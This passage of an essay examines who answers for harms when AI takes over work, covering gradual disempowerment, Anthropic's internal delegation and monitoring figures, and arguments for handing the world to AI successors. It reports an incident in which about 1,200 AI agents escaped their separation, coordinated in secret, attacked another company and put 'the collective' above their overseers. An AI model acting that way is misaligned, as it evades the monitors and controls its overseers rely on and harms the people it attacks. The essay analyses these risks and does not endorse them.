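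Others suggest that people can deliberately take on responsibility. In 2015 Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that someone of high enough standing could agree in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Maximilian Kiener has since defended a similar idea for AI in general. If a dam's owner makes this promise, the villagers know whom to sue, and he has a good reason to test the system. But the promise doesn't make him guilty of a flood he took every care to prevent, and it is worth no more than he can pay. No company could compensate for the loss of a civilisation, so such a promise is no substitute for caution.

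### Whether a machine could answer for itself

List's conditions for holding a company responsible, which concern moral judgement, information and control, could in principle apply to a machine. A company can meet them without being conscious, so a machine might not need consciousness either. Today's AI systems can explain why it is wrong to flood a village, but it is much less certain that such judgements guide them when they are working on another task.

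A responsible agent also has to last long enough to be held to account. When a court fines a company for a harm, the company that caused it is still there to pay. If a model runs as thousands of copies, each of which stops after a few hours, it is unclear which copy should be held to account for a harm, or what that would involve.

In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) considers whether a group of AI agents could be responsible. The example is an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined the attack. They invented rules for claiming tasks and stopping one another's work. Some risked ending their own runs to get information for the rest, and one wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective."

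Grinbaum argues that this collective had authority over its members, in the sense that they treated its instructions as reasons to act, but was not a responsible person. Its membership kept changing, it had no single procedure for making decisions, and no institution could hold it to account. By List's standards, too, the agents were more organised than a crowd of pedestrians but much less so than a ferry company. Grinbaum also warns that people will look for a ringleader, but the most prominent coordinator was not the main coordinator of the attack.

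To be responsible, a machine would need both the relevant abilities and some institution able to call it to account. Grinbaum generally holds that responsibility belongs to human practices of judging and settling conflicts, and is not a further ability that a system acquires once it is complex enough. This is only half right, because people can apply those practices to something that lacks the relevant abilities. In 1386 a court in Falaise, in Normandy, condemned a sow to death for killing a child, although the sow could not understand the charge.

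Even if a machine were fully responsible for its actions, its makers would still be responsible for making it. If a man brings up his son to be a burglar, the son is to blame for the burglaries, but the father is still to blame for raising him that way. So the third premise of the argument for handing over responsibility is false. Delegating can at most add someone to share the responsibility, and AI systems do not currently seem able to share it.

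### Losing control without deciding to

People might also lose control without deliberately handing it over or releasing a system they can't contain. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen even if no AI system seized power.

Kulveit and colleagues think economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People influence these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people, which in their view matters more. About 60% of American national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so firms must pay people and sell to them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and cooperative officials, which has given even autocrats a reason to educate their subjects. Ideas need people to believe them, so a creed that ruins its followers tends to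 die out with them.

If AI systems could work, fight and spread ideas better than people can, this dependence would disappear. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to one that did not. A government that got its revenue from taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Citizens could ask the government to protect their jobs, but the companies could spend some of their profits on persuading the government and the public to oppose this.

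People might stay rich while this happened. Kulveit and colleagues compare the milder outcome to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose art flourishes although they have little influence over the surrounding states. In the harsher outcome, people could no longer afford land and energy because machines put them to more profitable use.

The town with the buried tank shows how this would affect responsibility. Suppose the council puts off sealing the tank and buys an AI system to plan its maintenance, because the system is cheaper than engineers. The last engineer retires. Few residents have jobs, most get their news from AI assistants, and the town lives on taxes from a data centre that would leave if rates went up. Each change is reasonable and somebody chose it. In 2090 the councillors still vote, but none of them can follow the report on the tank or raise the money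 to seal it. The town can no longer prevent the tank from poisoning the people of 2326, though nobody decided to poison them.

If no one else can prevent the leak either, it has become a matter of chance, even if every AI system in the country predicts it correctly. If a single system controlled it, the leak would be a choice, but the town would not have made it.

No one has ever fully controlled the economy, and Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of its usefulness to its dependence on people, which nobody planned. But governments could still step in when they saw a definite danger, as they did with CFCs. Gradual disempowerment would take away that ability, and might do so without giving people a clear moment to object. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents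 and has no single defining event.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while firms still needed half their workers, those workers would keep much of their influence. The danger therefore depends on continued progress, but that is no reason to ignore it while progress continues.

People also sometimes keep political power after their work stops mattering economically. Pensioners do, and Norwegians kept their democracy when oil began to pay for much of their government. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and Norway had a parliament and independent courts long before it found oil. In many countries with weaker institutions, oil money has helped rulers ignore the public. These examples suggest that people can keep their vote after losing economic importance if they secure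 their institutions first.

A harder objection to answer is that well-designed AI systems would help people notice the problem and act together. A loyal assistant might warn its user where events were heading, and governments might use such systems to negotiate treaties and check that others kept them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning each system with its designers' intentions is not enough. A firm's loyal system may correctly advise it to replace its staff, just as a loyal adviser would tell each finance minister not to pay for a defence that mostly protects other countries. Better foresight would make an agreement easier to design, but people would still have to want one.

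The warning also makes it harder to plead bad luck. A government that ignores the warning and then drifts into this position is more like the careless keeper than the unlucky one.

### Delegation inside an AI company

AI companies use their own systems heavily, so they are a good place to see how far delegation has gone. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* stated that the company was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Anthropic published figures in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

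Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the scale from 0 to 5 that Anthropic used to measure AI's role in research and development. The research group Epoch AI devised the scale. At level 3, AI does large pieces of work under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, no person is involved. In August, Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the work measured, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

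These figures are based on Claude's ratings, not a direct record of who did what. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the work, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in using AI to assess AI's work and the lack of a standard method. The company also expects the figures to change if developers agree to slow down.

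Supervision is mostly automatic as well. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. A monitor screened every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions that month. The low rate might mean that the agents seldom tried anything dangerous, or that the monitor missed some of what they tried. A second monitor flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those went to a person.

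In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research, and about 12% of the portion used for AI-led research. Anthropic cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure of effort, because safety research often needs people's time more than chips.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, later examined Anthropic's internal data. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. It thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, but Anthropic told it that AI contributed mainly by assisting people and less by working fully autonomously.

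Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but says those models may already have crossed Anthropic's own threshold for an early warning.

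CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, complains that evidence on this subject comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking whether people's ability to oversee the research keeps pace with it. (One of them is Hilary Greaves, who wrote about cluelessness.)

Anthropic has not handed over the steering. Its staff supervise the work, and the company presents the delegation as its own decision, so it remains answerable for the results. But human review of code has become a bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A competitor could save time by reviewing less, which is the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The Decoder reports an Anthropic scenario in which people keep control of the direction and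 a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each employee would then answer for as much work as 100 to 1,000 people do now, and could read only a small part of it.

### Successors and descendants

Some people would welcome a complete handover. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), presented intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, and he later wrote that people should give them every advantage and bow out when they had nothing more to contribute. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the method by which machines learn from rewards, holds a similar view. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession to AI is inevitable because nobody can impose a common plan on humanity, researchers will discover how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and the most intelligent beings will eventually gain the most power.

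Sutton is right that humanity has no common plan, but governments protected the ozone layer without one. Even if succession were inevitable, that would not be a reason to welcome it. Moravec's comparison of machines to children is more persuasive. Parents do not usually think their own generation should control the world for ever, and it would be parochial to deny that a machine's life could matter just because the machine is not made of cells. Machines that could bear responsibility would satisfy Jonas's demand that responsible beings always exist, though not his demand that human life continue.

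But parents who make way for their children don't normally have to die to do so. People might one day choose to have fewer children and leave more of the world to machines. That would be very different from a company building machines that displace people who never agreed to it.

Whether the successors were worthy would also matter a great deal. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) expects that the moral code of superintelligent machines might diverge dramatically from what their makers taught them, and thinks this may be desirable. But he does not assume that greater intelligence brings better morals, and he has little confidence that machines would favour their makers. The machines might also have no experiences at all, in which case their civilisation could be full of inventions that nobody enjoys. Someone who wants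 worthy successors therefore has reason to delay the handover until people can tell whether they have built any.

Others think people should always keep the power to reverse course. In June Anthropic called for a verifiable international way to slow or pause AI development, which would preserve some of that power. But a tyrant could use the same controls to turn a good system to his own ends. Reversing course also takes skill, and people who have not run a power station for fifty years may be unable to take over when they want to.

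Even if the living keep control of AI systems, they are not entitled to use it to bind later generations for ever. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and proposed that every constitution and law should lapse after that period. Two years later Thomas Paine attacked the presumption of "governing beyond the grave". Their objection would be much stronger against a machine that could enforce its makers' values indefinitely. Slavery was still legal in the British colonies in 1800. If Parliament had then set such a machine to preserve existing law, later generations could not have abolished slavery.

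Lewis feared planners who would shape their descendants' minds, and a machine could carry out such a plan long after the planners were dead. Giving the machine excellent values would not fully answer this objection, because later people could not correct any mistakes in them. The same problem would remain if the machine developed its own values and our descendants could not overrule it. Each generation therefore has to inherit the power to reverse course.

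Jefferson's rule is too strict if it means that nothing should last. Every generation leaves its children a language, a climate and buildings they did not choose, and parents cannot raise a child without teaching it some values. A permanent decision is easier to justify when it leaves later people able to disagree. If the council seals the tank, the people of 2326 will have clean water, and they can still decide that sealing it wasted £2 million.
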